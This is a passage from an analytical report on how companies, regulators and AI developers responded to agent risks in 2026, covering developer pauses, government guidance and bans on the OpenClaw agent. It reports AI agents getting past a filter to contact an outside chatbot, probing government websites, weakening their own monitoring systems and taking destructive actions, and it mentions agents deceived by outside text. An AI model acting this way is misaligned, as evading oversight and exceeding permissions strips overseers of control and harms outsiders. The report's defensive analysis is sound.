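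Anthropic said on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. It still released Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

OpenAI paused again that month. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got past a filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October.

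The August pause has clearly ended. OpenAI said it would end the September pause only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute has since tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on its simulated company network, so at least some tool use and testing have resumed. In October, two of OpenAI's agents weakened the systems monitoring them, so the company either resumed some agent work within weeks or never stopped all of it.

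A short pause delays a developer by weeks, which is a much smaller loss than giving up a product. It helps only if the developer uses the time to fix something, and the incident in September shows that OpenAI had not fixed everything in August. Pausing training also doesn't protect customers who have already given an earlier model too much access.

### Official advice and what firms do

The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published their guidance on 1 May 2026, between the first bans and the summer's break-ins, according to CISA (2026), the American agency that protects civilian networks.

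The agencies advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks, expand step by step, and keep reassessing their agents as threats change. In a passage that ASIS International quotes, they ask organisations to put "resilience, reversibility, and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and standards mature.

TechInformed recommends that a person approve any action that has a large effect or is hard to reverse, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. If an agent asks to delete logs, for example, the system should hold the request until a person has reviewed it. These rules would have covered both Amazon's deleted environment and the loss at PocketOS, as long as nobody had permissions broad enough to bypass them.

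A company that follows the guidance and limits its agent to low-risk tasks may give up most of the gain if its valuable work is risky, and the agencies do not share that loss. The agencies also set no date or measurable standard for when practices will have matured, so an anxious manager could treat "start with low-risk tasks" as "never do anything else". The company with the invoices could follow the advice by starting its agent on typing, testing it against planted messages, and then allowing payments of up to $500 to known accounts.

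Surveys suggest that many firms move faster than the agencies recommend. Delinea, which sells software that controls access to computer systems, found that 90% of organisations had pressed their security teams to loosen identity controls, the rules on who or what may log in. Illumio, which sells software that separates parts of a network, found that 62% had deployed before safeguards were in place. Both vendors gain when managers believe their controls are inadequate. The figures also don't measure how much risk the firms took, because they count a request to simplify one login the same as a request to give an agent administrator rights.

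OpenClaw's developers describe the opposite problem. *OpenClaw Enterprise* (Lin, 2026) reports that use of persistent agents remains limited and that most organisations' IT departments ban platforms like OpenClaw by default. Lin bases this on feedback from organisations but gives no count, and he is introducing a product meant to overcome such bans. McKinsey's survey offers some support, since most large companies were not yet expanding agents beyond pilot projects. Some may have lacked a good use for agents, however, rather than been cautious about them.

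The same company can restrict some AI agents and push to adopt others. Its IT department may forbid an unfamiliar agent that employees download themselves, while its sales managers press for faster approval of one from an established supplier. A survey of whether companies have "deployed agents" or "banned agents" would miss this. It would be better to ask companies which systems each agent can change without a person's approval.

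### Possible loss, competition and recent incidents

The table compares the main cases by what the organisation could lose, what had just happened and what pressure it faced to go ahead.

| Decision | Possible loss | Recent incident | Pressure to adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean companies ban OpenClaw | Internal systems and users' data | Leaks and unwanted messages elsewhere | Popular with developers, but unproven at work |
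| China warns state bodies and banks | Public records and bank systems | Rapid, uncontrolled installation | Weak inside government offices |
| Chinese districts offer subsidies | Mostly borne by firms and their customers | The same | Strong, because districts compete for firms |
| Amazon promotes AI coding | Outages in a cloud service | None widely known before the first outage | Strong, with a usage target and its own product to sell |
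| American banks limit agents | Customers' money and data | OpenAI's break-in | Probably strong, since they restricted agents instead of removing them |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause work | Harm to outsiders, lawsuits and regulation | Their own models' break-ins | Strong, so most pauses were short |

The size of the possible loss seems to explain who restricted agents. In China, state banks and new firms could read the same warnings about the software in the same week, but the authorities restricted the organisations whose failure would hurt the most people. The Korean companies also held large amounts of user data.

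Recent incidents explain the timing better. American banks could have lost as much in June as in November, but some tightened their controls only after an OpenAI model broke through security barriers. Amazon made peer review mandatory after an outage, although anyone could have foreseen that an engineer with broad permissions might bypass the two-person rule. An incident can give a firm new information, but it may also just make managers listen to the security team. Companies that wait for an incident before they act will be poorly protected if the first one is catastrophic.

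Competition usually pushes firms to go ahead with AI agents, but Korean shopping sites show that it can have the opposite effect. Nam (2026), in *Why Naver, Coupang block, Gmarket, SSG embrace AI agent shopping*, reports that the market leaders Naver and Coupang restrict agents that belong to their customers, while their smaller rivals Gmarket and SSG.com allow them limited access. Industry officials say the leaders earn money from advertising and shopper data, which they could lose if an agent did the browsing. The smaller sites hope that agents will bring them customers.

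All four sites face similar security risks from a stranger's agent, so risk alone doesn't explain why they chose differently. Security may not fully explain other bans either. A company that sells its own AI products may have good security reasons to forbid a rival's agent and also benefit commercially from the ban. Amazon had a commercial incentive to play down the risk of its own agent, because admitting that Kiro had caused an outage would have made Kiro harder to sell.

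None of the organisations in the table published an estimate comparing the hours an agent would save with the losses it might cause, though they may have made such estimates privately. Their stated reasons mostly concern loss of data or control. Amazon's only known target measured how many people used AI, not what they achieved with it. A usage target can make the use of agents grow faster than the evidence of their benefits, because employees can meet it by giving agents work that did not need them.

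### How long the bans lasted

Some companies that banned OpenClaw were soon using other agents. In June 2026, four months after Naver's ban, Anthropic (2026) announced that Naver had deployed Claude Code across its entire engineering organisation and that thousands of its engineers were using it. Anthropic is a vendor describing its own customer, and it didn't say what access the engineers gave the agent. It also wrote that the engineers wanted to diversify their coding tools, so they had probably been using others already. Naver had objected to one product that employees could install and connect as they pleased, rather than to agents in general.

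Samsung Electronics had kept outside AI off its internal network since before DeepSeek's release, according to Dong-A Ilbo. By June 2026, the Samsung group's IT services company was deploying Claude to employees across Samsung Electronics, including Claude Code and Cowork, an agent for office work. After the long ban, Samsung could still buy the same models as other companies, but the ban may have left it with less practice using AI, which takes months to build.

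In October, Kakao's head of AI safety told a developer conference that the company was building a system to detect, assess and respond to risks from agents, and would soon add the technical safeguards to its own services (Park, 2026, *AI 에이전트 위험 사전에 잡는다…카카오, 세이프티 장치 마련 속도*, in Korean). This doesn't show that Kakao lifted its ban on employees using OpenClaw, and Meta may also have kept its ban.

OpenClaw has moved towards a version that companies could approve. Cloud providers began offering it as a managed service while Gartner was calling its risk unacceptable, according to The Register's *Clouds rush to deliver OpenClaw-as-a-service offerings*. In September, the OpenClaw Foundation announced OpenClaw Enterprise, which began at OpenAI. The foundation develops it with Red Hat and NVIDIA. The enterprise version adds sandboxes, finer permissions, records of what agents do and firm boundaries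 between trusted and untrusted work. Lin described it as ready for internal pilots, with a first full release due later in the year.

OpenAI and Red Hat were already running such pilots. An OpenAI employee quoted by Lin says the company's agent can trace a fault, write a fix and merge it into the shared code, and calls this "kinda game changing". Such an approved agent may have more authority than the personal assistant that other companies banned in February. The new controls can limit what a deceived agent can reach, but they don't stop outside text from deceiving it. A company that replaces a ban with an approved version should therefore decide separately whether the agent may read outsiders' messages and whether it may merge code without a person's review.
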